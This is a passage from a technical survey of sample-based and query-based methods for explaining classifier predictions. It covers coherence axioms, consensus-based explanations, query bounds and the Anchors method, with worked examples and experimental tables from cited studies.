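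Suppose someone proposes 20 particular features as an explanation and checks them on 10,000 rows drawn uniformly at random. A row matches the instance on all 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Half of all matching inputs have the other prediction, so a row is a counterexample with probability $2^{-21}$. The probability that the explanation passes is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-21}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.995.$$

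The check accepts the 20 features about 99.5% of the time, although fixing them leaves the two possible predictions equally likely. This happens because the sample has about a 99.1% chance of containing no matching row. It would need about 6.3 million rows to have a 95% chance of containing a counterexample.

Searching for a short explanation makes this worse, because the search can try many sets and keep one that happens to pass. There are about 273 million sets of nine features. Each has only about a 0.006% chance of passing on 10,000 rows, but on average about 15,600 of them still pass. An explainer that minimises the number of features will very often find such a set and present nine features as sufficient when the model needs all 40.

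This is an extreme case, because few real classifiers depend on every feature for every input. But rows that match on many features are usually rare whatever the model is, so an explainer should report how many rows matched to let users recognise a check that tested nothing. A higher number does not prove that an explanation is true, since the false explanation $\{1\}$ has more support on the seven rows than the true explanation $\{2,4\}$.

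Fresh queries that hold the 20 features fixed would easily refute them, since each query has a 50% chance of being a counterexample. They are hard to refute in this example because a fixed sample almost never contains the relevant inputs.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Explanations checked only against a sample sometimes contradict each other, which shows that at least one of them is false for the classifier. On the seven rows, "$x_1 = 1$" is an AXp for the row 1111 and its prediction 1, and "$x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$" is an AXp for the row 0010 and its prediction 0. Both apply to the input 1010, where they imply different predictions. The classifier predicts 0 for this input, so the first explanation is false.

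Explanations for different predictions are coherent if no possible input matches more than one of them. Explanations that are valid over the whole feature space are always coherent, because the model would otherwise have to give two predictions for the same input. Explanations that are valid on a sample can be incoherent, but any input that matches two of them must be outside the sample, because a row in the sample that matched both would be a counterexample to one of them.

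Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier give an example in which one applicant gets a loan because he is at most 45 years old, and another is refused because she earns at most 50,000. A 30-year-old who earns 40,000 matches both explanations, so he cannot tell whether he would get the loan. Researchers have found the same kind of inconsistency in the rules that Anchors produces.

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives another example from the zoo dataset, which describes 101 animals by 16 features and divides them into seven classes. An AXp for classifying the antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk, and an AXp for classifying the crow as a bird is that it has feathers. No animal in the data has both features, so both explanations pass a check on the sample, but they contradict each other for an imaginary animal with both.

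Such a contradiction can help someone who can query the model, because testing an input that matches both explanations is certain to refute at least one of them, whereas a random input may match neither. Someone with only a fixed sample can tell that at least one explanation is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Cooper and Amgoud conclude that explaining from samples involves a trade-off between computational complexity and coherence.

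### Properties that no explainer can combine

An explainer might avoid contradictions by choosing carefully which explanations to return. To find out how far this can work, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui define ten axioms for explainers. They treat an explainer as a function that takes a sample and one of its rows, the instance, and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a set of feature values.

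| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Every explanation consists of feature values of the instance. |
| Validity | No row with another prediction matches an explanation. |
| Success | Every instance has at least one explanation. |
| Coherence | Explanations for different predictions never match the same possible input. |
| Irreducibility | If any feature is removed from an explanation, some row with another prediction matches it. |
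| Strong irreducibility | The same, but the matching input can be anywhere in the feature space. |
| Completeness | The explainer omits a set of the instance's values only if some row refutes it. |
| Strong completeness | The same, but the refuting input can be anywhere in the feature space. |
| Monotonicity | An explanation remains one when the sample grows. |
| Counter-monotonicity | A larger sample never adds an explanation. |

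An explainer that satisfies feasibility and validity returns only WAXps on the sample. If it also satisfies irreducibility, it returns only AXps on the sample.

The central result is that no explainer can satisfy feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility on every sample. The proof first shows that feasibility, success and coherence together imply validity. Suppose an explanation of the instance $x$ matches a row $y$ with a different prediction. Then $y$ also has an explanation (by success) and matches it (by feasibility), so $y$ matches explanations for two different predictions, which violates coherence.

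The published proof continues with a sample of three rows from three classes. Four inputs of the running example are enough to prove the result for two classes:

| Row | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1 |
| 1001 | 0 |
| 1101 | 1 |

The rows 0000 and 1000 differ only on feature 1 and have different predictions, so every valid explanation for 0000 includes $x_1 = 0$. This condition already excludes both rows with prediction 1, so irreducibility rules out adding any other condition, and "$x_1 = 0$" is the only possible explanation for 0000. Similarly, 1001 and 1101 differ only on feature 2 and have different predictions, so the only possible explanation for 1101 is "$x_2 = 1$". Success requires the explainer to return both explanations, but 0101 matches both, which violates coherence.

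Both explanations are also false of the classifier, which predicts 1 for 0101 and 0 for 0100. Adding the condition $x_2 = 0$ to the first would remove the contradiction, since "$x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$" cannot match an input with $x_2 = 1$, but nothing in the sample justifies including it.

Coherence also conflicts with completeness. An explainer that returns every WAXp on the sample necessarily returns the contradictory ones.

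Irreducibility similarly conflicts with monotonicity. In a sample of 1111 and the four inputs that differ from it on one feature, the only AXp for 1111 is $\{2\}$, so an explainer with success and irreducibility must return it. Adding the row 0110 to the sample changes the AXps to $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. The explainer must then withdraw $\{2\}$ and return a new explanation, which violates both monotonicity and counter-monotonicity.

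Someone designing an explainer must therefore decide which property to give up. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui keep success because lawmakers want people affected by automated decisions to receive an explanation. They keep coherence because explanations should not be erroneous, and they accept that some explanations will include superfluous features. The argument for success is strong, but the argument for coherence assumes that removing contradictions removes errors, and explanations that don't contradict each other can still be false.

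These axioms concern abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives a similar analysis of counterfactual explanations, which describe how to change a prediction, and identifies five fundamentally different types.

### Irrefutable explanations

One way to guarantee both success and coherence is to discard every WAXp that contradicts any WAXp for another prediction. The remaining WAXps are irrefutable explanations. Every instance has at least one, because the complete set of its feature values matches only the instance itself and so is never discarded. A program can remove features from this set until it can remove no more.

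A program can check for rivals without trying every one. For each row with a different prediction, it takes all the row's feature values and drops those that disagree with the proposed explanation. The remaining values form the longest possible rival from that row that can match the same input as the proposed explanation. If this rival is not a WAXp on the sample, no shorter rival from the row is one either.

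To test $\{2,4\}$ for 1111 against the row 0000, for example, the program drops features 2 and 4, which leaves "$x_1 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$". No row with prediction 1 matches these conditions, so they form a valid rival, which contradicts $\{2,4\}$ on the input 0101. The program therefore discards $\{2,4\}$, even though $\{2,4\}$ is true of the classifier and the rival is false. It also discards $\{1,2\}$, which is true as well, because of the false rival "$x_3 = 1$ and $x_4 = 0$".

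The only minimal irrefutable explanation for 1111 is $\{1,2,4\}$, which has no valid rival:

| Row with prediction 0 | Longest possible rival to $\{1,2,4\}$ | Row that refutes the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | $x_3 = 0$ | 1000 |
| 0010 | $x_3 = 1$ | 1111 |
| 0011 | $x_3 = 1$, $x_4 = 1$ | 1111 |
| 0110 | $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 1$ | 1111 |

This explanation is true of the classifier, though longer than necessary. Its truth depends on the classifier's prediction for the input 1101, which is not in the sample. Another classifier could agree with all seven rows but predict 0 for 1101, which would make the explanation false for that classifier. The explanation is "irrefutable" only in the sense that no explanation from the same sample contradicts it.

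On the zoo data, the method produced a minimal explanation for the antelope that used 14 of the 16 features, including that it has hair, four legs and a tail and is not venomous. Mencía and colleagues count only 59 distinct rows in the data, while fifteen binary features and one with six values allow 196,608 combinations. So few rows leave many rival explanations that the data can't rule out, and an explanation has to be very specific to avoid contradicting any of them.

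The published time bound for testing one irrefutable explanation is $O(m^2n^2)$ for $m$ features and $n$ rows. The steps in the proof add up to only $O(mn^2)$, because there are at most $n$ rivals and testing each takes $O(mn)$. The larger bound is the time to find a minimal explanation by deletion, which takes $m$ tests. With 250 features and 100,000 rows, one test can take 2.5 trillion steps, compared with 25 million for an ordinary WAXp.

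### Surrogate models

A surrogate explainer avoids this computation by training a simpler classifier, such as a decision tree, that gives the same prediction as the model on every row of the sample. It then explains this classifier, instead of the model, over the whole feature space. A decision tree that matches the sample always exists, because the training algorithm can keep splitting until each row has its own leaf. For binary features, standard algorithms build the tree in $O(m^2n)$ time, and explaining it also takes polynomial time.

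The explanations are coherent because they are all true of the same tree. For the zoo data, a standard algorithm produced a tree that tests for milk first. The antelope's explanation is that it gives milk, and the crow's is that it does not give milk and has feathers. The two explanations no longer contradict each other, and the antelope's has one feature instead of 14.

The short explanation depends on the tree's predictions for animals that are not in the data, and the model's predictions for those animals may differ. For example, the tree trained on the seven rows tests only $x_1$, so the surrogate explainer explains every prediction of 1 by "$x_1 = 1$" and every prediction of 0 by "$x_1 = 0$". These two explanations are coherent and agree with all seven rows, but both are false of the original classifier, which disagrees with the tree on five of the nine missing inputs.

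Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui acknowledge that the choice of surrogate is essentially arbitrary. They also prove that, for any coherent set of WAXps that explains every row, some classifier agrees with the sample and makes every explanation in the set true. If an input matches one of the explanations, this classifier assigns it the class that the explanation is for. Coherence ensures that no input receives two classes. Inputs that match no explanation can receive any class.

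This result means that explanations with success and coherence could all be true of *some* classifier that fits the sample, but not necessarily of the one the user wants to know about. The explanations in an incoherent set cannot all be true of any classifier, so checking for coherence can expose errors but cannot rule them out.

The experiment with the zoo data does not measure how often surrogate explanations are false. The researchers assumed a classifier that labels all 101 animals correctly but did not specify its predictions for other inputs. Without those predictions, neither the one-feature explanation nor the 14-feature one can be checked against the classifier.

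### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier give up success instead. Their explainers return only AXps on the sample and guarantee coherence, but some instances may receive no explanation. The method uses argumentation theory, which studies how to choose between conflicting claims. Each AXp becomes an argument for a class, and two arguments attack each other if they are for different classes and can match the same input. The seven-row sample gives seven arguments:

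| Argument | Condition | Class | Attacked by | True of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | E, F, G | no |
| B | $x_2 = 1$, $x_4 = 1$ | 1 | D | yes |
| C | $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$ | 1 | D | no |
| D | $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | B, C | no |
| E | $x_2 = 0$, $x_3 = 1$ | 0 | A | yes |
| F | $x_2 = 0$, $x_4 = 1$ | 0 | A | yes |
| G | $x_3 = 1$, $x_4 = 0$ | 0 | A | no |

The explainer then looks for stable extensions. These are sets of arguments that do not attack each other but attack every argument outside the set. Here there are four: {A, D}, {A, B, C}, {D, E, F, G} and {B, C, E, F, G}. The explainer selects some of the extensions and accepts only arguments that belong to all the selected ones, which guarantees coherence. The result depends on how it selects them:

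| Extensions selected | Accepted arguments | Rows explained | Explanation for 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | none | 0 of 7 | none |
| those with the most arguments | B, C, E, F, G | 5 of 7 | $\{2,4\}$ |
| those that explain the most rows | A, D | 7 of 7 | $\{1\}$ |
| those that cover the most classes | none | 0 of 7 | none |

Selecting for the most arguments gives the true explanation for 1111 but leaves 0000 and 1000 unexplained. Selecting for the most rows explains every row, but it uses the two false arguments that the surrogate tree also produced. Both methods guarantee coherence, and the seven rows give no reason to prefer the first, which happens to be right. Selecting for the most classes fails because {A, D} and {B, C, E, F, G} each cover both classes but share no arguments.

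The researchers tested these methods on five datasets about income, diabetes, lending, survival on the Titanic and reoffending. The table shows the percentage of instances that received an explanation:

| Extensions selected | Income | Diabetes | Lending | Titanic | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| most arguments | 40 | 60 | 48 | 43 | 48 |
| most instances explained | 14 | 36 | 42 | 81 | 96 |
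| most classes covered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On three datasets, selecting the extensions that cover the most instances explained fewer instances than selecting those with the most arguments. This can happen when several extensions tie, because the explainer keeps only the arguments they share. On the lending data, both methods explained fewer than half of the decisions.

A second experiment measured how common contradictions are. For each dataset, the researchers built the whole feature space, drew random samples of different sizes and counted the AXps that no other AXp attacked:

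| Share of the feature space in the sample | Unattacked AXps across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 to 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.04 to 3.48% |
| 75% | 2.84 to 16.39% |
| 93.75% | 38.96 to 66.66% |

They interpret these figures as the share of correct explanations, but the experiment only measures how often explanations conflict. An attack does not make an argument false. In the running example, all seven arguments are attacked and three are true. An unattacked argument can also be false. A sample with only the rows 0000 and 1000 gives the explanations "$x_1 = 0$" and "$x_1 = 1$", which do not contradict each other but are both false of the classifier.

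The study shows that contradictions are not limited to tiny samples or artificial classifiers. Even when the sample covered 93.75% of the feature space, between a third and three fifths of the AXps contradicted another AXp, and at least one explanation in each such pair is false. However, the samples were uniform, and the researchers note that real inputs may occupy only a small part of the feature space. If so, many of the contradictions may concern inputs that never occur.

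## Explanations from a sample that are certain to hold

An abductive explanation drawn from a sample is certain to hold only if no input missing from the sample could be a counterexample. Mencía and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. They start with the rows of the sample and merge them into shorter explanations, called consensus-based explanations, using a rule that never introduces an error.

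### Merging rows

The rule is the consensus operation of propositional logic. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who rents and has debts, and also everyone who owns a home and is under 25. If every applicant either rents or owns, the bank also refuses everyone who has debts and is under 25, whether they rent or own.

In general, the operation removes a feature $i$ with the possible values $v_1, \ldots, v_d$. It needs one WAXp $T_j$ for each value, all for the same class, and combines them into $R$:

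$$T_j = (x_i = v_j) \wedge \Gamma_j, \qquad R = \Gamma_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge \Gamma_d$$

Here $\Gamma_j$ stands for the other conditions in $T_j$. An input that matches $R$ has one of the values $v_j$, so it also matches the corresponding $T_j$ and receives its class. $R$ is therefore a WAXp too, unless its conditions contradict each other and no input can match them. The argument works only if the $T_j$ cover every value of the feature. For example, if some applicants live with their parents, the bank's two rules no longer determine the outcome for every young applicant with debts.

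Each row gives an initial WAXp consisting of all the features, because no other input matches all of the row's values. In the seven-row sample, 1000 and 1100 both have the prediction 1 and differ only on feature 2. Merging them removes this feature and leaves "$x_1 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$ and $x_4 = 0$". The set $\{1,3,4\}$ is therefore certain to be a WAXp for 1000, and it is that input's only AXp over the whole feature space.

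For the instance 1111, the seven rows prove only the full set $\{1,2,3,4\}$. Removing any feature would require a row that differs from 1111 on that feature alone, and the sample has none. Suppose someone queries the classifier on 0101, 0111 and 1101, and it predicts 1 each time. Merging 1101 with 1111 removes feature 3, and so does merging 0101 with 0111. The two results differ only on feature 1, so merging them leaves "$x_2 = 1$ and $x_4 = 1$", which proves $\{2,4\}$.

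### Why nothing can be missing

The main theorem is that a WAXp on the sample holds for every classifier that agrees with the sample if and only if the sample contains every input the WAXp covers.

If the sample contains every input the explanation covers, those inputs all have the explained prediction, because otherwise the explanation would have failed the check. The explanation therefore holds for any classifier that agrees with the sample. If a covered input is missing, some classifier agrees with every row but assigns that input another class. The explanation is false for that classifier, so the sample can't guarantee that it holds.

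The same condition is necessary and sufficient for monotonicity, meaning that an explanation stays valid however the sample grows. If the sample is missing an input that the explanation covers, a larger sample could include that input with a different prediction, and the explanation would fail. If the sample already contains every covered input, no new row can match the explanation, so none can invalidate it.

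Merging produces exactly these explanations. Any input that matches the result of a merge also matches one of the merged explanations, so the result covers only rows that merging started from. (When the merged explanations differ in their other conditions, the result does not cover everything they cover. The published proof claims that it does, but needs only the weaker statement above.) Conversely, if the sample contains every input that an explanation covers, we can merge these rows over one free feature after another until only the explanation's own conditions remain.

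The consensus operation therefore amounts to an exhaustive search of the inputs that match the explanation, with no inference about unseen inputs. Consensus-based explanations never contradict each other and are irrefutable in the sense of the previous section. But an explanation can be true without being certain. The explanation $\{2,4\}$ was true, but the original seven rows did not make it certain, because they also fit the decision tree that predicts 0 on 0101.

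The guarantee holds only if each feature has finitely many values, and it covers only classifiers that agree with the table. Wrong labels or badly chosen bins can therefore make the result false for the model, as with any check on a sample.

### Counting rows

A program can test for certainty by counting. The set $X$ is a consensus-based explanation for the instance $(v, c)$ exactly when

$$\Big|\big\{(x, c) \in S : \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\big\}\Big| = \prod_{i \notin X} |D_i|.$$

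The left side counts the matching rows with the right prediction, and the right side is the number of inputs that $X$ covers. The count takes $O(mn)$ time, the same as the ordinary check on a sample. The table must not contain duplicate rows, since they could make up for missing inputs in the count.

A deletion algorithm finds a minimal consensus-based explanation with $m$ such tests, in $O(m^2n)$ time. Listing all of them is also feasible, because an instance has at most $n$. The sample must contain every input that a consensus-based explanation $X$ covers, including one that agrees with the instance on exactly the features in $X$. Each row agrees with the instance on exactly one set of features, so it can account for only one explanation in this way.

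The program goes through the rows that have the instance's prediction, notes where each agrees with the instance and tests that set. For 1111 and the ten rows that include the three queries, it gets:

| Row | Agrees with 1111 on | Matching rows with prediction 1 | Inputs covered | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | $\{1\}$ | 4 | 8 | no |
| 1100 | $\{1,2\}$ | 3 | 4 | no |
| 0101 | $\{2,4\}$ | 4 | 4 | yes |
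| 0111 | $\{2,3,4\}$ | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1101 | $\{1,2,4\}$ | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1111 | $\{1,2,3,4\}$ | 1 | 1 | yes |

The set $\{1,2\}$ fails only because 1110 is missing, so one more query would prove it.

With up to $n$ tests, computing the whole list takes $O(mn^2)$ time. The shortest explanation on the list is a smallest consensus-based explanation, whereas finding a smallest AXp on a sample is NP-hard. Finding a smallest consensus-based explanation is easier because so few sets qualify. A program can also skip every row that differs from the instance on more than $\log_2 n$ features, since the sample is too small to contain all the inputs that the corresponding set would cover.

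### The price of certainty

An explanation that leaves $k$ binary features free covers $2^k$ inputs, so proving it requires $2^k - 1$ queries in addition to the instance. If a method accepted the explanation without querying one of these inputs, it would also accept it for a classifier that differs only on that input, where the explanation is false, because both classifiers would give the same answers to its queries.

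For a model with 40 binary features, proving that a ten-feature explanation holds takes about a billion queries, one for each combination of the other 30 features. At a thousand queries per second, that is about 12 days. With 250 features, an explanation of the same length requires about $10^{72}$ queries. A sample of a million rows can include every combination of values for at most 19 features, because 20 features have more than a million combinations. An explanation of a 250-feature input that is certain to hold based on such a sample must therefore include at least 231 features.

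This bound assumes nothing about the classifier. Someone who knows more about it can rule out some of the classifiers that agree with the sample, and may need far fewer queries. For a monotonic classifier, the algorithm in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) finds an exact AXp with two predictions per feature, or 500 for 250 features. The classifier in the running example is not monotonic. Suppose someone applied the algorithm to 1111 anyway, testing the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. The inputs 1110, 1100 and 1000 all receive the prediction 1, so the algorithm would free features 4, 3 and 2 and return the false explanation $\{1\}$.

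A weaker assumption is that every input has a WAXp with at most $s$ features, as is true of, for example, a decision tree that tests at most $s$ features on any path. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that random inputs can then expose false explanations of this length. A false explanation has a counterexample, which itself has a WAXp with at most $s$ features. With binary features, at least a fraction $2^{-s}$ of the inputs that match the false explanation therefore receive the counterexample's prediction.

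A random input matches $s$ given feature values with probability $2^{-s}$, so it refutes a particular false explanation with probability at least $4^{-s}$. For 250 features and $s = 5$, about 28,000 random inputs have a 99% chance of refuting every false five-feature explanation. The published bound is lower, of order $2^s s \log m$, but its proof omits the probability that a random input matches the explanation. Blanc and colleagues also prove that, even under this assumption, the worst-case number of queries grows at least like $2^s$. The parity classifier from the previous section, which needs all 40 features for every input, shows what goes wrong when the assumption is false.

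### Certain explanations in real datasets

Mencía and colleagues computed consensus-based explanations for every row of three datasets: the zoo data; kr-vs-kp, a set of chess positions used to predict whether a player wins; and a set of cars classified into four categories. The car data contains all 1,728 possible combinations of feature values, so its consensus-based explanations are exactly the WAXps over the feature space.

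| | zoo | kr-vs-kp | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Distinct rows | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Consensus-based explanations per row | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
| Average size of the smallest | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
| Smallest for any row | 14 | 31 | 1 |
| Average time per row | 0.0005 s | 2.13 s | 0.22 s |

Computing time is not a problem, but the explanations for the first two datasets are long. The smallest explanation of a typical row leaves out only one or two features, and for 16 of the 59 animals it leaves out none. An explanation of a chess position can have 34 conditions, and few people would learn much from a list that long.

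The chess result is still better than a random sample of the same size would give. With 36 binary features, such a sample would almost never contain two inputs that differ on a single feature. In the actual data, nearly 94% of the rows have an explanation with fewer than 36 features, so the rows must be clustered. The paper presents the difference between zoo and kr-vs-kp as a sign that larger samples give more succinct explanations. However, the smallest explanations use about 94% of the features in both datasets, which differ in much more than size.

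In a second experiment, the researchers tested the effect of sample size on the car data and two smaller datasets, mux6 and corral, each of which contains all 64 combinations of six binary features. They picked 5% of the rows as instances, then added random rows to the sample, 5% at a time, until it contained every row. The smallest explanations became shorter as the sample grew, gradually on the two small datasets but mostly near the end on the car data.

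Mencía and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the greater size of the car data, and a calculation supports them. In mux6 or corral, a set of three features covers eight inputs, and a sample of 95% of the feature space has about a 70% chance of including them all. In the car data, a set of two features, one with three values and one with four, covers 144 inputs, and the chance is below 0.1%. Random sampling is an inefficient way to prove that such a set is an explanation. Someone who can query the model needs to check only the 143 inputs other than the one being explained, while 95% of the feature space is more than 1,600 inputs.

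### Deciding whether a feature is necessary

A program can check whether a feature is necessary, meaning that it is in every AXp, with very few queries. By the duality, feature $i$ is necessary exactly when $\{i\}$ is a CXp. The program therefore holds all the other features at the instance's values and tries each other value of $i$. The feature is necessary if the prediction ever changes. This takes at most $|D_i| - 1$ queries, or one for a binary feature.

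The test takes few queries when features have few possible values, because it varies only one feature at a time. For 1111, the four queries 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 show that feature 2 is necessary and the other three are not. If a numerical feature can take infinitely many values, one changed prediction still proves that it is necessary, but no finite number of unchanged predictions proves that it is not.

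Necessary features can be used to detect false explanations, because a correct explanation must include all of them. On the seven rows, $\{1\}$ is an AXp for 1111, but it is false because it lacks feature 2, which is necessary. Adding feature 2 gives $\{1,2\}$, which happens to be correct, though in general adding the necessary features may not be enough. For the parity classifier, 40 queries show that all 40 features are necessary, so any shorter explanation is false, even if it passes a check on 10,000 random rows. Mencía and colleagues propose using their method this way, to check and correct shorter explanations from other tools rather than replace them.

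A fixed sample can show whether some features are necessary. A row that differs from the instance only on feature $i$ and has a different prediction proves that $i$ is necessary, while a consensus-based explanation without $i$ proves that it is not. In the experiments, the first test found at least one necessary feature for 7% of the rows in zoo, 32% in kr-vs-kp and 76% in car.

The sample can also show that a feature is relevant, meaning that it is in at least one AXp. On the ten rows of the running example, $\{2,4\}$ is certain. The row 0110 has prediction 0 and differs from 1111 on features 1 and 4. Every AXp inside $\{2,4\}$ must contain a feature on which this row differs, so it must contain feature 4, which is therefore relevant. Feature 2 is relevant by the same argument with the row 0011.

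Proving that feature 3 is irrelevant takes two more queries. The input 1011 shows that $\{2\}$ is a CXp, and 1110 makes it certain that $\{1,2\}$ is sufficient. Every AXp must therefore contain feature 2, and it must also contain feature 1 or 4 because of the row 0110. Since $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ are both sufficient, there are no other AXps. The complete list is now certain, although four of the sixteen inputs are still unknown.

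### Is necessity harder with an open model?

An engineer who has a classifier's weights can also run it on the $|D_i| - 1$ inputs that the query method of Mencía and colleagues uses, so having the weights cannot make checking necessity harder. It is therefore misleading to contrast the method, as they do, with the NP-hardness of checking necessity from the model itself for many kinds of classifiers.

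This is consistent with earlier results. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single WAXp test on the set of all features except $i$ decides whether $i$ is necessary. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that, for neural networks with binary inputs, deciding whether a feature is necessary for a given instance takes polynomial time, but the global version, deciding whether it is necessary for every possible instance, is co-NP-complete.

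Checking necessity can be hard for a single instance if one feature has an enormous domain. For example, a 64-bit number can encode 64 true-or-false variables, which a model could use to evaluate a difficult formula. The query method would not avoid this difficulty, because it might need $2^{64} - 1$ queries.

Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it is in at least one AXp, is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, although checking a single explanation of such a model takes only two predictions. The problem is hard because of the number of sets that might contain the feature. The sample-based test for relevance avoids this difficulty only by leaving some features undecided.

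## Explanations that hold with high probability

Proving that an explanation has no exceptions takes a query for every input it covers, which becomes impractical once a few dozen features are free to vary. Allowing a small share of exceptions makes the task far easier. A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that, when fixed at the instance's values, keeps the prediction the same for most inputs rather than all.

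### Precision and the number of draws

The precision of a set $X$ is the probability that an input matching the instance on $X$ receives the explained prediction. It depends on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which specifies how likely each input is:

$$\mathrm{prec}_{\mathcal{D}}(X) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\kappa(x) = c \ \Big|\ \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big]$$

The error rate is one minus the precision. If all sixteen inputs of the running example are equally likely, these are some of the precisions for the instance 1111:

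| Fixed features | Matching inputs | With prediction 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 7 | 43.75% |
| $\{1\}$ | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| $\{2\}$ | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| $\{3\}$ | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| $\{4\}$ | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| $\{1,3\}$ | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| $\{2,3\}$ | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| $\{1,2\}$ | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| $\{2,4\}$ | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Every WAXp has a precision of 100%. The set $\{1\}$, which passed the check on the seven rows, has only 62.5%.

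In a large feature space, a program can test a set by holding its features fixed, drawing the others from $\mathcal{D}$ and querying the model. Suppose the error rate is at least $\varepsilon$ (here a probability, not a distance). Each draw then keeps the prediction with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$, so the probability that $N$ independent draws all keep it is at most

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^N \leq e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

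A set with an error rate of at least $\varepsilon$ keeps the prediction on all $N$ independent draws with probability at most $\delta$ if $N \geq \ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 300 draws are enough. If all 300 keep the prediction, the user can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, meaning that a set with such an error rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

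The bound does not depend on the number of features or the size of the model. Raising confidence by reducing $\delta$ from 5% to one in a billion increases the number of draws only from 300 to 2,073. Ruling out smaller error rates requires a larger increase, with about 30,000 draws needed for a rate of 0.01%.

Only matching inputs count towards $N$, and a fixed dataset may contain just ten. Even if all ten have the right prediction, the bound only rules out error rates of about 30% or higher.

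The bound also assumes that the set was chosen before seeing the draws. A program that tests $K$ sets has more chances of a lucky pass, so it can divide $\delta$ by $K$ to compensate, which gives $N \geq \ln(K/\delta)/\varepsilon$. The deletion algorithm makes 250 tests on 250 features. With fresh draws for each test, it needs 852 per test, or 213,000 in total. If a program reuses one fixed sample for every test, $K$ must count every set the search could have returned. There are 273 million sets of nine features out of 40, so each set would need 2,243 matching rows, but the 10,000 random rows in the earlier parity classifier example contained only about 20 matches per set.

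Sampling can still miss a rare counterexample. Suppose 30 binary features are free and one of the billion or so matching inputs gets a different prediction. The set of fixed features is then not a WAXp, but 300 uniform draws have less than one chance in three million of finding that input. Ruling out such a low error rate with 95% confidence would take about 3.2 billion draws, three times as many as trying every input. Sampling saves time only for users who can tolerate a much higher error rate.

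If some draws do change the prediction, the program has to estimate the precision instead of just testing for errors. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, guarantees that $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ draws are enough to estimate the precision to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 18,400 draws.

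### How Anchors works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built Anchors (2018) on this kind of estimate. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, the goal is the shortest rule whose precision is high enough. Anchors instead looks for coverage, the probability that an input matches the rule. As *MAnchors* (2025) describes it, Anchors seeks the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The search goes as follows:

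1. Start with the empty rule, which matches every input.
2. Create candidates by adding one of the instance's feature values to each current rule.
3. Draw inputs that match the candidates and query the model to estimate their precision.
4. If a candidate reaches the threshold with enough confidence, return the one with the greatest coverage.
5. Otherwise keep the most precise candidates and return to step 2.

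Giving every candidate the same number of queries in step 3 would be wasteful, so Anchors treats the step as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, each query is a play, and a play wins when the model's prediction stays the same. The algorithm uses most of its queries on the candidates that are hard to tell apart and soon drops those that are clearly worse.

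For the input 1111 and the uniform distribution, the best single feature is feature 2, with a precision of 75%. If $\tau$ is 95%, the search continues and finds $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. Each has a precision of 100% and covers a quarter of the inputs, so Anchors would return a true AXp. If $\tau$ is 70%, the search could stop at $\{2\}$, which is wrong for a quarter of the inputs it covers.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats an anchor's precision as a measure of how sufficient the explanation is, and averages it over instances to evaluate the explainer. A high average can hide individual explanations with low precision.

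### Checking Anchors with a solver

The solvers described earlier can test whether a rule from Anchors is a WAXp if the model has been encoded. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. For each of five datasets, they trained a model with 50 trees of depth 3 per class and used Anchors and LIME to explain every distinct row. They then used a solver to search the whole feature space for a counterexample to each explanation.

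| Dataset | Rows explained | Anchors rules with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Average features, Anchors | Average features, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

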